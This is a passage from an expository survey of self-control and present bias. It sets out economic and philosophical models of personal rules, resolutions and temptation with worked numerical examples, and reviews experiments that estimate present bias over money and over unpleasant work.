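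In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person who breaks her rule on Saturday "just this once" can't erase the lapse by deciding that it doesn't count, because on Sunday she will still treat it as evidence of how strong her willpower is. The model also predicts that strict control in childhood can leave an adult less willing to test her willpower, since a child who has no choice learns nothing about it. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledged that no study had directly tested whether people keep rules to protect their reputation with themselves.

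Ainslie objects that they need poor memory only because they start from the present-bias formula, and that hyperbolic discount curves lead to the same bargaining more directly. They assume poor memory because a game that repeats forever among selves who know their own preferences has infinitely many equilibria, as Krusell and Smith found with saving. Ainslie accepts this multiplicity as a fact about people. He thinks nobody can predict a person's choice from her incentives alone, because a small change in how she classifies the occasion may reverse it.

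### Rules that become too strict

Suppose the woman is under such strain on Saturday that she would lose 8 units by abstaining instead of 3. The benefit of abstaining is only 7, so even someone with no present bias would give in. But she may know that on Sunday she will read any lapse as weakness, whatever the excuse. If she is strong-willed, a lapse would then lose her another 5 units, because on an ordinary Sunday she would get 7 by trying and only 2 by not trying. The total of 12 feels like 8.4, which is more than 8, so she abstains. If she is weak-willed, the total at stake feels like only 3.2, so she gives in. Since only the weak-willed woman lapses, reading a lapse as weakness turns out to be correct. The strong-willed woman would have been 1 unit better off under a rule that allowed for the strain.

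Bénabou and Tirole use over-strict personal rules to explain the behavior of misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. Such a person seems to an observer to have a β above 1, but she actually fears that her β is low. They predict that over-strict rules are most common among people with little confidence in their willpower. They also predict that when excuses are hard to check, weak-willed people control themselves less and strong-willed people become more rigid.

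Some evidence suggests that people find their own rules too strict. Kivetz and Simonson asked people to choose in advance between possible lottery prizes. About a quarter preferred a treat, such as a massage or a fancy wine, to cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on things like rent. When the alternative was credit towards grocery bills, 92 per cent took the cash. The people who chose treats were protecting a pleasure from their own thrift, but their answers do not show that they were thrifty because they doubted their willpower. The application to anorexia is an illustration and is not based on clinical data.

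### Self-control as attention

Benhabib and Bisin (2005), in *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control*, describe a form of internal control that needs neither precedents nor reputation. A person has a spending plan and an automatic urge to spend more. She can override the urge by keeping the plan in mind, but this takes attention, so she does it only if giving in would be worse for her than the effort of attending to the plan.

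For example, suppose she has 100 to spend over two periods, does not discount the second, and gets utility equal to the square root of what she spends in each. She plans to spend 50 in each period, for a total utility of 14.14. If she is tempted to spend 60 now, giving in reduces the total to 14.07, a loss of 0.07. If she is tempted to spend 90, giving in reduces it to 12.65, a loss of 1.49. With an attention cost of 0.5, she lets herself spend 60 but stops herself from spending 90.

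Small exceptions don't threaten this person's plan, because she knows she will make more of them later and sets her saving goal accordingly. If her temptations grow, she controls herself more often but saves less when she does. Benhabib and Bisin note that the pattern depends on attention taking the same effort whatever the size of the temptation. If larger temptations require more effort, she may resist some small ones too. They cite evidence that people's spending responds much less to large windfalls than to small changes in income, but Fudenberg and Levine's model of pocket cash predicts something similar.

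Ainslie objects that the model describes a person who controls herself by directing her attention before the temptation takes hold. The laboratory tasks behind the model last fractions of a second, so we can learn little from them about someone who sits beside an open bottle all evening, thinks carefully about drinking from it, and still refuses.

### Refusing to reconsider

Some philosophers regard refusing to reconsider a decision as central to willpower. Michael Bratman argued that intentions are mental states distinct from beliefs and desires. Once a person has formed an intention, she treats the question as settled, so she and others can make plans that depend on it. They could not do so if she reconsidered every time her desires changed.

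Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention meant partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution under pressure from those desires. A smoker who has resolved to quit keeps her resolution by refusing to reconsider it. She may still remind herself of it and of her reasons, which Holton compares to inspecting the bolts on a sluice gate without removing them.

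Holton draws on Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Children waited less well when they could see the cookies, even if these were the two they would earn. Those who waited longest sang, covered their eyes or played with their hands, and now and then repeated what they were waiting for. This fits Holton's account, although he accepts that a child who falls asleep no longer needs willpower. He also argued that willpower tires like a muscle, but larger tests have since failed to confirm the ego-depletion experiments he relied on. His claim about reconsidering does not depend on those experiments.

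Holton doubts that precedents can motivate self-control in the way Ainslie claims. A smoker's wish to quit would outweigh her wish for this cigarette only if she believed that refusing it would make her quit and that smoking it would prevent her from ever quitting. Yet many people quit only after several failed attempts. The objection is strong if the link between this choice and quitting has to be certain, but in a long series of choices a lapse only has to change the odds of quitting.

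Holton also argues that keeping a resolution feels like a struggle, whereas acting on the stronger of two desires does not. Ainslie offers the counterexample of Orthodox Jews who smoke on weekdays but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining then takes little effort. Confidence in a rule seems to make it easier to keep, which is hard to explain if willpower always consists of effort.

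Holton's smoker refuses to consider an exception, since weighing one already means suspending the resolution. But she has to keep refusing while the cigarette is in front of her. Holton later described a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to act and one not to let temptation deflect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first.

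### Keeping a plan one no longer prefers

Bratman himself raised the difficulty that if merely intending to do something were a reason to do it, people could give themselves reasons to do anything. Holton gives the example of a young, healthy smoker for whom one more morning cigarette would do almost no harm. It is reasonable for her to smoke it if she has resolved to quit next week but not if she has resolved to quit today, even though the two cases differ only in her resolution.

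Holton's solution is to distinguish reconsidering a resolution from revising it. He argues that a settled tendency not to reconsider resolutions is reasonable because people who have it do better in the long run. The resolution itself is not another reason to weigh against the rest. Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) sets out two principles that a critic might hold. The weaker one forbids forming an intention that one expects it will be rational to reconsider and revise. The stronger one forbids forming an intention that one would rationally revise if one did reconsider it. A smoker who resolves to quit, knowing that reconsidering would lead her to smoke, violates the stronger principle, but she can satisfy the weaker one if it is rational for her not to reconsider.

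This defence implies, uncomfortably, that her conduct is reasonable only while she doesn't examine it. Holton limits this problem by requiring that the persistence itself be reasonable. For example, a man who resolves out of curiosity to go two days without water, and carries on despite a terrible thirst, is merely stubborn.

Edward McClennen went further with what he called resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the best plan and carries it out, even where she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh at that point. The sophisticated woman with the cinema coupon uses it on the first and worst of four films because she expects to give in later. If she were resolute, she would wait for the last film, worth 13.

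The plan is hardest to keep on the third Saturday, when the film showing is worth 8 and the last one, worth 13, feels like only 6.5. McClennen argues for waiting on the grounds that a person who would give in at this point, and knew it, would have used her coupon two weeks earlier. This is a good reason to be a resolute person, but less clearly a reason to act like one on the third Saturday, when she already has the benefit of having waited and could make an exception just this once. Bratman suggests asking how she will see the choice once the plan is over. She will then compare 13 with 8 and be glad she waited, and this counts in favour of keeping the plan, whereas the mere fact that she once intended to wait does not.

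Ainslie, and Bénabou and Tirole, can reject the charge altogether, because their rule-follower does not act against her present preference. She prefers to refuse the cigarette because she believes that her choice now will affect whether she smokes later ones. If she stopped believing that, she would have no reason to refuse, and on their accounts she would smoke.

### Whether a rule-follower is a rational planner

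If a rational planner is someone whose choices look like the best way of pursuing some objective, most of these people qualify, but some qualify too easily. Ainslie's woman always takes whatever promises the largest discounted reward, but she also decides which later choices today's choice stands for, so almost any behaviour would fit. Benhabib and Bisin's spender meets a stricter test, because she has one lasting plan and a stated cost of attending to it. In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2001) say that each temporary self in their model optimises and draws correct inferences from what it knows, but that the series of selves as a whole does neither.

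The claim is most convincing if it means that a person foresees her lapses and manages them. A personal rule is one way to do this. A person with a rule can sometimes carry out the plan she wanted, whereas sophisticated selves can only plan around one another. Holton's smoker also manages her lapses, but she does so by declining to calculate when a planner would be expected to.

None of these accounts establishes that a personal rule serves a goal that is truly the person's own. Ainslie traces both sensible planning and compulsiveness to the same bargaining between present and future selves, so keeping a rule faithfully does not prove that the rule is good for the person. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people with compulsive rules want outside help as much as people who give in to every impulse do, but they want a way to stop themselves from obeying the rule.

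## The view that much apparent weakness of will is error or reasonable caution

Much of the evidence for present bias comes from people choosing between a small sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Someone may take the small sum without the inner struggle that Ainslie's and Holton's smokers go through. She may doubt that the larger sum will arrive, find it hard to judge what it will be worth to her, or happen to be impatient that week. Ericson and Laibson list the risk that the other party won't pay and distorted forecasts of the future among the possible causes of present-focused choices.

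### A reward that may never arrive

Sozou (1998), in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, considered a person who discounts delayed rewards only because something may destroy them first. If the rate of loss, λ, is constant and she knows it, a reward survives for a time t with probability e^(−λt), and she discounts exponentially. If she doesn't know λ, she has to average over the values it might take. Suppose her beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Then

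chance of survival = ∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is Ainslie's hyperbolic curve. It flattens because a reward that is still available after thirty weeks is probably safe, so a thirty-first week adds little risk.

For example, suppose a stranger offers a woman 4 units now or 6 in a week, and k is 1 per week. The chance that he keeps his word for a week is 1/2, so the 6 units are worth 3 to her and she takes the 4. If he instead offers her 4 units in four weeks or 6 in five, they are worth 4/5 and 6/6 to her, so she prefers to wait for the 6. Her preference reverses between two offers made on the same day, a pattern that economists often read as present bias.

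She will nevertheless keep her plan. If the stranger is still honouring his promises after four weeks, she has learned that he is fairly reliable. The chance that he lasts another week is now 5/6, so the 6 has an expected value of 5 and she waits for it. Halevy would call her preferences time-consistent but not stationary. She has no use for commitment, and nothing about her needs correcting. Because it predicts that she will keep her plan, Sozou's mechanism cannot explain why some people in Read and van Leeuwen's study ordered fruit for the following week and then took chocolate on the day.

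Risk seems to matter a great deal in choices about money. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) describes an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma with hypothetical payments. When payment was certain, 82 per cent of subjects preferred $50 immediately to $55 in four weeks, but only 37 per cent preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30. When each payment had a 50 per cent chance of being made, the figures were 39 and 33 per cent, so immediacy had much less effect. Ordinary caution can't account for all of this, because halving the chance of each payment should not change which one is worth more. People seem to value certainty for its own sake, and only immediate rewards are certain.

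### A future that is hard to picture

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe someone who cares about the future exactly as much as the present but cannot see it clearly. She judges a future event by imagining it. Her impression is right on average, but it contains random error, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay. A sensible forecaster gives less weight to a blurred impression and more to what such events are usually worth. If that is zero on average, with variance σ², and the error variance grows by s² per period, then her estimate of an event worth u is on average

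u/(1 + αt), where α = s²/σ²

With α at 1 per week, her numbers match those of the woman who dealt with the stranger. She knows what 4 units are worth now, estimates 6 units next week at 3 on average, and takes the 4. When both rewards are four weeks further off, her estimates average 0.8 for the 4 units and 1 for the 6, so she tends to favour waiting. When the four weeks are up, she knows the value of the 4 units but still has to estimate that of the 6, so she tends to switch. She breaks her plan, but she would not have wanted anyone to hold her to it, because she trusts her later, clearer view more than her earlier one.

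The theory predicts that people will seem more patient in matters they know well and less patient when they are distracted. The second prediction fits the dessert experiment, in which people memorising seven digits chose cake more often, but the theory doesn't explain why the digits made no clear difference when people saw only photographs of the desserts. It also gives people no reason to pay for commitment, as some do.

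### Patience that varies at random

A person's patience may simply vary over time. Suppose that each month a woman's discount factor is 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, and that in January she considers whether to take 6 units in February or 9 in March. If she had to decide in January, she would use the average factor, 0.7, value the 9 at 6.3 from February's standpoint, and choose to wait. If her factor in February turns out to be 0.5, the 9 is worth only 4.5 and she takes the 6. An observer would record a preference reversal, but in January she already wanted to take the 6 if she turned out to be impatient. Leaving the choice open is worth 7.05 to her on average (half of 8.1, the value of the 9 when her factor is 0.9, plus half of 6). This is more than the 6.3 from committing to wait, so she would refuse to commit in advance.

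*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) uses borrowers of this kind to reconsider a well-known argument about loans. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) argued that present bias explains why some credit contracts offer good terms for early repayment and penalise late repayment. Naive borrowers expect to repay early, and then don't. Heidhues and Kőszegi thought that a standard model without present bias would predict roughly the opposite kind of contract.

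Chatterjee and Garrett show that competing lenders offer a borrower a choice between spending later on good terms and spending earlier on worse ones, even if she has consistent preferences and correct beliefs about how patient she will be. In their model, she draws a new discount factor each period and may or may not overestimate her future patience. The lenders want to give her more in the periods when she values the future highly, but they cannot observe her patience. They therefore attach the good terms to a long wait, which discourages her from claiming them when she is impatient.

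The two explanations lead to opposite judgments of contracts that penalize late repayment. Heidhues and Kőszegi judge borrowers by their long-run preferences and find that they borrow too much and repay too late. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, people often spend too late, and a regulator who knows no more than the lenders cannot make a borrower with correct beliefs better off. This theoretical result does not show that real borrowers have variable patience rather than present bias, but it does mean that penalties for late repayment are weak evidence of a self-control problem.

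### The same pattern without any delay

The woman who deals with the stranger, the poor forecaster and the changeable borrower all respond sensibly to their circumstances. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether people instead make mistakes when they combine a sum of money with a length of time.

The experimenters gave 500 people two kinds of valuation task. In one, a subject made hypothetical choices between a payment of $40 to $52, delayed by up to seven years, and a list of smaller sums available earlier. The point at which she switched to the earlier payment showed how much she thought the later one was worth. In the other task, every payment was immediate, but the larger one was described as having shrunk repeatedly, by 4 per cent each time. A subject might have to value "$50 shrunk 12 times", which comes to $30.64. She had a chance of being paid according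 to her answers, so a wrong valuation could lose her money. Because there was no delay, neither impatience nor temptation could affect the right answer.

The hyperbolic pattern appeared in both tasks. Subjects undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times, as if the numbers of steps were more alike than they are. The implied yearly discount rate fell as the number of steps grew, 86 per cent as steeply as it did with real delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted the present-bias formula to the shrinking task, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 per step but also a β of 0.85. With those numbers, the formula gives a value of $40.80 for $50 shrunk once, but the correct value is $48. Economists would normally consider the same β in choices about delayed money strong evidence of present bias.

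People who put lower values on shrunken payments also tended to put lower values on delayed ones. After controlling for the number of steps or months, the correlation between a subject's two valuations on matching questions was 0.34. That is high for a predictor of choices over time, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Enke and colleagues have two further kinds of evidence that bear on the objection that the shrinking task requires arithmetic, whereas a person choosing between $40 now and $50 next year can consult her own wishes. First, they asked another 645 people to value delayed payments and say how sure they were of each valuation, and they repeated some questions to see whether the answers changed. Answers given with no doubt and no inconsistency showed only a tenth as much decline in impatience as the others. A further 500 people, who chose between real food-delivery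 vouchers, showed the same link. Second, when the experimenters wrote dates or sums as arithmetic expressions and gave subjects 25 seconds to answer, the hyperbolic pattern became stronger.

These results do not support Gabaix and Laibson's theory as it stands, because the theory attributes the errors to the difficulty of foreseeing the future, and the shrinking task involves no future payoffs. People seem to have difficulty combining several quantities into one value.

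An experimenter can avoid these errors when measuring present bias by offering a choice between money today and more money in six months, then offering the same choice with both payments delayed by six months. The gap between the payments is the same in each choice, so a person who misjudges six-month gaps will misjudge both in the same way, and the error cancels out when the two choices are compared. Present bias does not cancel out, because β reduces only the later payment in the first choice but both payments in the second.

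In Enke and colleagues' experiments, delaying both payments lowered the implied yearly discount rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. In the shrinking task, the equivalent change raised the rate by nearly 4 points, so valuation errors, if anything, make present bias look smaller in this design. The drop from delaying both payments was also no larger among people who doubted their answers. Some present bias over money therefore seems to be real, but it is much smaller than estimates based on the shape of the discount curve.

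### Choices about unpleasant work

Money is a poor test of present bias because people can save it or borrow against it. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) instead asked people to schedule tedious work, such as transcribing text, which can't be saved the way money can.

The experimenters recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and analysed the choices of 80. The work was transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. In the first week, subjects divided tasks between the second and third weeks at five different exchange rates, so that doing one task fewer in week 2 might mean doing half a task more in week 3, or one and a half. In the second week, when the earlier work was due immediately, they faced the same choices again. The experimenters then picked one of each subject's choices at random and required the subject to carry it out. Everyone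 who finished received $100 in the seventh week, however they had divided the work, so the timing of the money could not affect their decisions.

On average, subjects assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose in advance and 24.1 when they chose that week. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.89 for work. Many of the same subjects also divided $20 between earlier and later dates, and their estimated β for money was between 0.97 and 0.99. Subjects' present bias over work did not predict their present bias over money. Earlier studies that took care to make early and late payments equally reliable and convenient had also found almost no inconsistency over money on average.

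The design counters most explanations that involve no weakness of will. The two working days were a week apart in both rounds of choices, so errors in judging a week's delay should have affected both rounds equally. Someone who followed Sozou's reasoning would have kept her plan. Poor forecasting is a less likely cause than usual, because every subject had to do ten tasks of each kind before choosing and so knew how tiresome they were. Subjects who put off more work were also more likely to accept a later offer to bind themselves, which someone who merely forecasts badly has no reason to do.

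Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, added a measure of foresight. Over seven weeks, 100 people chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when the work was immediate. They wanted 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks in the present than on any future date, as the present-bias formula predicts, and the estimated β was 0.83. Their predictions implied that they understood at most 24 per cent of their bias, so the β they expected of themselves was no lower than about 0.96.

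The same experiment also found an error unrelated to immediate gratification. People agreed to 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when asked just after working, as though they would always be that tired. In another effort experiment, the economists Zachary Breig, Matthew Gibson and Jeffrey Shrader rejected the hypothesis that present bias is the only source of inconsistent choices. People's responses to information about their own past choices fitted simple optimism.

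Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, point out that Augenblick and Rabin had to assume the same β for work and for money, because their subjects were always paid later. In the new experiment, people chose work for each of three consecutive days and received all their pay on the third, so some decisions concerned immediate work and others immediate pay. Subjects chose 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one and predicted a gap of 10 per cent. For work, estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and estimates of the expected β from 0.80 to 0.88. For money, β did not differ reliably from 1.

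This supports the contrast between work and money but is weaker evidence about foresight. Cerrone and colleagues analysed only 80 of the 138 people they recruited, partly because they excluded those whose answers were least orderly. The gap between the actual and expected β could be due to chance. Their subjects also had to predict only a day or two ahead, which may have made the task easier than in the seven-week study.

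Variable patience is the hardest alternative to exclude. As Cerrone and colleagues explain, Strack and Taubinsky showed in 2026 that if an experimenter knows only which option people preferred in advance and which they preferred on the day, new information about their own wishes can explain the switch, even when most people switch in the same direction. Someone who will usually want cake slightly more than fruit, but will occasionally badly regret eating it, can sensibly order fruit in advance and still take cake on most days. Read and van Leeuwen's snack choices could be explained the same way. Experiments that measure how much more a person would have to be paid to work today can separate this explanation from weakness of will, which is a strong reason to prefer studies that vary the wage.

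### How much present bias remains

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) also found this contrast between money and other things when they pooled 86 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. After correcting for the tendency to report striking results, they estimated β at 0.94 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for everything else (0.64 to 0.86).

| | β for work or other non-monetary rewards | Expected β for the same | β for money |
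|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | Not measured | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | About 1 | Not measured separately |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.93 to 1.09 |
| Cheung and colleagues | 0.75 | Not estimated | 0.94 |

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, reached a more cautious conclusion from 220 estimates in 28 articles, all based on experiments in which people divided money or work between dates. They too found that the type of reward mattered most, but the difference between types shrank when they corrected for selective reporting. According to Reddinger, their corrected β for work was between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the correction method.

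Reddinger suspects that such experiments understate the bias. They usually carry out only one of a subject's many choices, picked at random, so a subject who shirks today's work has only a small chance of escaping it. In Reddinger's study, workers divided 360 counting tasks between one Wednesday and the next, choosing first on the Monday and again on the Wednesday itself. When each choice had a 10 per cent chance of being carried out, the estimated β was 0.895. When the choice made on the day was certain to be carried out, it was 0.281. A β that low means a worker would accept more than three units of effort next week to avoid one today. This is an extreme result from a single experiment, and the size of the effect is doubtful until others repeat it. But if the direction is right, people's lapses in ordinary life, where giving in takes effect at once and for certain, are worse than most laboratory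 estimates imply.

For money, most of what economists have read as present bias is probably error or caution, and the remaining β is close to 1. For unpleasant work, most of these estimates lie between about 0.7 and 0.9, which is a real bias but far milder than the 0.5 used in many worked examples. The woman who naps when her β is 0.5 would exercise if it were 0.83, because −6 + 0.83 × 8 is +0.64. Even a mild bias can harm someone who doesn't foresee it, like Kleinberg and Oren's naive agent, who put off the same task every day with a β of 0.8.

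## Whether the rival models make different predictions

Error and caution do not explain all present-focused behaviour, and several rival models could account for the rest. Ericson and Laibson sort such models by whether a person in the model wants commitment and whether her preferences stay the same over time.

| | Preferences stay the same | Preferences change |
|---|---|---|
| Wants commitment | Gul and Pesendorfer's tempted agent; the long-run self in planner models | A series of present-biased selves with some foresight; other hyperbolic discounters |
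| Does not want commitment | An exponential discounter; someone who fears that a reward will never arrive; Gabaix and Laibson's poor forecaster | A fully naive present-biased person; someone who misperceives time or risk |

Models that Ericson and Laibson do not list fit the same cells. Masatlioglu and colleagues' dieter with limited willpower belongs at the upper left, because her rankings never change. Bénabou and Tirole's rule-keeper starts from present bias and belongs at the upper right. The borrower whose patience varies at random belongs at the lower left, and people who make mistakes when combining sums with delays belong at the lower right. Ericson and Laibson hesitate to classify only the planner models. The long-run self is consistent, but they think it would be odd to call a whole person consistent when her parts want different things.

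In principle, an observer can tell the rows apart by offering people a restriction that has no other benefit. The columns are harder to tell apart, because an observer can't infer from people's choices to bind themselves whether their preferences have changed. The dispute is therefore sharpest in the top row, where a tempted agent, a planner and a far-sighted series of selves may all choose the same restriction.

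### A cost of resisting or a risk of giving in

In Gul and Pesendorfer's lunch example, a menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, a menu with only the burger is worth 4, and a menu with both is worth 7. They attribute the drop from 10 to 7 to the effort of resisting the burger. Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, get the same value of 7 by modeling a person who loses nothing by resisting but sometimes gives in.

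They imagine a struggle at lunchtime between two parts of the woman. The planner cares about u + v and wants x, the option for which that sum is highest. The doer cares only about v and wants y, the most tempting option. Each spends effort, as interest groups do when they lobby a government, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Winning is worth

- v(y) − v(x) to the doer, and
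- [u(x) + v(x)] − [u(y) + v(y)] to the planner.

Write d for the doer's effort and p for the planner's. A little more effort by the doer raises its chance of winning at the rate p/(d + p)², and a little more by the planner raises its own chance at the rate d/(d + p)². Each adds effort until a further unit would bring in exactly one unit of expected benefit, so

p × (doer's stake) = (d + p)² = d × (planner's stake)

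The two efforts are therefore in the same proportion as the two stakes. When the stakes are added together, the v terms cancel and leave u(x) − u(y), which gives

chance that the doer wins = [v(y) − v(x)] / [u(x) − u(y)]

In the morning the woman judges lunch by u alone. She expects u(x), less the chance of losing control multiplied by what she would then lose:

u(x) − chance × [u(x) − u(y)] = u(x) − [v(y) − v(x)]

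With Gul and Pesendorfer's numbers, the dish has a v of 0 and the burger a v of 3, so the doer wins with probability 3/6, or 0.5. The menu is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, the same value it has in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

One woman eats the dish every day and finds it a strain, while another eats the burger every second day. Both would give up as much as 3 units to lunch at the vegetarian restaurant, so we cannot tell them apart by their choices among menus.

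The match depends on leaving the effort of the struggle out of the woman's welfare. Each side spends 0.75 units of effort, and if she counted the planner's share as a loss, the menu would be worth 6.25 to her. Bénabou and Pycia leave the effort out because, on their interpretation, she cares in the morning only about what she will end up eating.

They also let a cue, such as the smell of frying, strengthen the doer. If the smell doubles the effect of the doer's effort, the odds of giving in rise from even to two to one, and the menu's value falls to 6 although the items on it are the same.

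### The general result and its limits

Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, obtain a similar result with an agent who has no self-control and so never struggles against temptation. Like a person in Strotz's model, she takes whatever she most wants at lunchtime, but in the morning she doesn't know how strong the temptation will be. Suppose she will choose by v + Au, where A is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A high A means a mild temptation, since u then counts for more. The dish scores 10A and the burger 3 + 4A, so she eats the burger whenever A is below 0.5. This happens half the time, so the menu is again worth 7.

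Dekel and Lipman prove that this works for every menu and every choice of u and v in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. It also works if the agent who loses utility by resisting temptation is herself unsure what will tempt her.

The two kinds of divided person can still choose differently, for example when the menu also includes a chicken sandwich with a u of 7 and a v of 2. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent still eats the dish, and her menu is still worth 10 − 3 = 7. In Bénabou and Pycia's struggle, the person never eats the sandwich because it is neither side's favourite. Dekel and Lipman's agent eats the burger when A is below one-third, the sandwich when it is between one-third and two-thirds, and the dish otherwise. Her average u is (4 + 7 + 10)/3, which is also 7.

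The model with costs of resisting can reproduce the model without self-control only if the strength of temptation is smoothly uncertain. If a person without self-control knows exactly how strong her craving will be, a tiny change to a menu can make the menu's value jump, and the model with costs of resisting cannot reproduce that jump.

If menu choices fit a model in which the agent faces random temptations and has no self-control, they also determine how likely each kind of temptation is. If they fit a model in which the agent can resist uncertain temptations through unpleasant effort, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit equally well. The woman whose menu is worth 7 might, for example, have a one-in-four chance of an irresistible craving, which leaves her with a payoff of 4. Otherwise she resists a milder craving, and the effort lowers her payoff by 2, to 8. The menu is still worth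 7 on average, but she eats the burger a quarter of the time.

### Observations that can separate the models

Dekel and Lipman show that an economist can separate the two models by observing both which menus people choose and what they choose from them. Suppose two women each value a burger at 4 and the other meal on the menu at 10, and each eats the burger half the time. The one without self-control loses only by eating the burger, so she values the menu at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The other has an overwhelming craving half the time and a mild one the rest of the time, which she resists with effort that lowers the meal's value to her by 1. She values the menu at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5, so she would give up 3.5 to have the burger removed, while the first woman would give up 3. In general, if two such people choose alike from every menu, the one who also finds resisting unpleasant wants commitment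 more. Observing only what people eat would generally not be enough to separate the models, since both allow a person's choice to vary from day to day.

The models differ most clearly in their predictions about someone who pays for a restriction that doesn't change what she does. As Ericson and Laibson point out, a present-biased person has no reason to buy one, but a person who finds resisting temptation unpleasant does. Seeing a woman choose one healthy lunch doesn't prove that she would always resist, because a woman with an even chance of giving in also eats the healthy dish half the time. The economist needs to observe many lunches or many similar people, or ask the woman what she expects to do. Le Yaouanq starts from Dekel and Lipman's agent and uses the same two stages of choice to study naivety.

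Raio and Glimcher (2021) measured how much people would pay to avoid temptation in five studies and found that the amounts responded to stress, incentives and how much the temptation varied. They interpret the payments as the cost of self-control. Bénabou and Pycia's argument implies that a payment considered alone could equally reflect a fear of giving in, which stress might also increase.

Experiments on mental load are a less decisive test. People who had to remember seven digits chose cake more often, but almost any of the models can explain this if load changes one of its parameters (the cost of restraint, the doer's strength, or β). The better argument for rising costs of restraint is that this one assumption explains several findings. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine use a single such model to fit the effect of load, some well-known puzzles about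 risk, and the effect of making rewards less likely.

The timing of commitment also provides evidence. In *Temptation and commitment in the laboratory*, subjects repeatedly faced an option that gave an immediate benefit but substantially reduced their earnings. Many paid to remove it. Most who committed or gave in did so at the first opportunity, but some held out for a while. If resisting were equally hard every time, someone willing to pay for relief should have paid at once, so the delay suggests that resisting became harder with repetition. Some subjects may instead have needed a few rounds to discover how tempting the option was.

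### A test with a story and a dull task

*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) describes an experiment designed to find people who expect to resist a temptation but still want it removed. Each of 120 subjects at New York University wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. For the next 45 minutes, the subjects had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second and type in the latest number at five unpredictable moments. Each correct answer earned $2, but anyone who read the winning story during the task was paid for only four of the five.

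Beforehand, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and a free choice. Toussaert used their rankings to set the odds of receiving each menu, but gave everyone at least an even chance of the free choice. This let her observe people who had asked for the story to be removed but could still choose to read it. She also asked how much money they would give up, or how many extra minutes of the task they would do, to get a menu they had ranked higher. In the second column of figures below, one menu counts as better than another only if the subject would give up money or time to get it.

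| Ranking of the menus | By stated rank | By willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| No story, then free choice, then story (tempted, expects to resist) | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| No story, then the other two equally (tempted, expects to give in) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No story and free choice equally, then story (not tempted) | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Free choice, then a strict order of the other two | 28.3% | 16.7% |
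| No story, then story, then free choice | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Story, then free choice, then no story | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Any other, including complete indifference | 13.3% | 15.0% |

If subjects had ranked the menus at random, 7.7 per cent would have fallen in the first row. Three people fell in the second row, the only one that fits a present-biased person who knows her β and wants commitment.

The subjects in the first row did almost exactly what they had predicted. Classified by stated rank, there were 43 of them, and only one expected a person with the same ranking to read the story. Of the 27 who ended up with the free choice, one read it, compared with a quarter of the other subjects. Under the stricter classification, 1 in 16 read it, compared with about a fifth of the others, a gap that could be due to chance.

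A risk of giving in would explain these rankings only if people paid to avoid a very small risk. Toussaert found that subjects who thought they might read the story did not pay more to remove it. They offered 13 cents on average, while those who thought reading it very unlikely offered 15. Subjects who were curious about the story offered 20 cents and the others 7. A cost of resisting predicts this difference, although the comparison rests on 43 people. On average, their offers were also close to their expected loss, which is the money they would lose by reading the story multiplied by their estimated chance of reading it. The amounts alone therefore do not rule out the risk of giving in as an explanation.

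Subjects may have used up attention trying not to think about the story. Among those who could choose whether to read it, 32 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, against 52 per cent of those whose access had been removed. Some of that gap arose because people who wanted the story removed were better at the task. After Toussaert allowed for this, a difference of 19 percentage points remained, though it was only marginally significant.

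The results give less support to Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms as a description of everyone. Their Set Betweenness axiom rules out ranking a free choice above or below both fixed menus. At least 41 per cent of the subjects did so by stated rank, and at least a quarter did so by willingness to pay. Many seem to have wanted to keep their options open.

The experiment also doesn't show that present bias is rare elsewhere. Subjects planned and acted within two hours, in a room with no other distraction and with at most $2 at stake. Toussaert suggests that the effort of resisting temptation may matter most in settings like this, and that present bias with imperfect foresight may explain behavior better where people face more uncertainty and have more chances to delay.

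### What choices over time reveal

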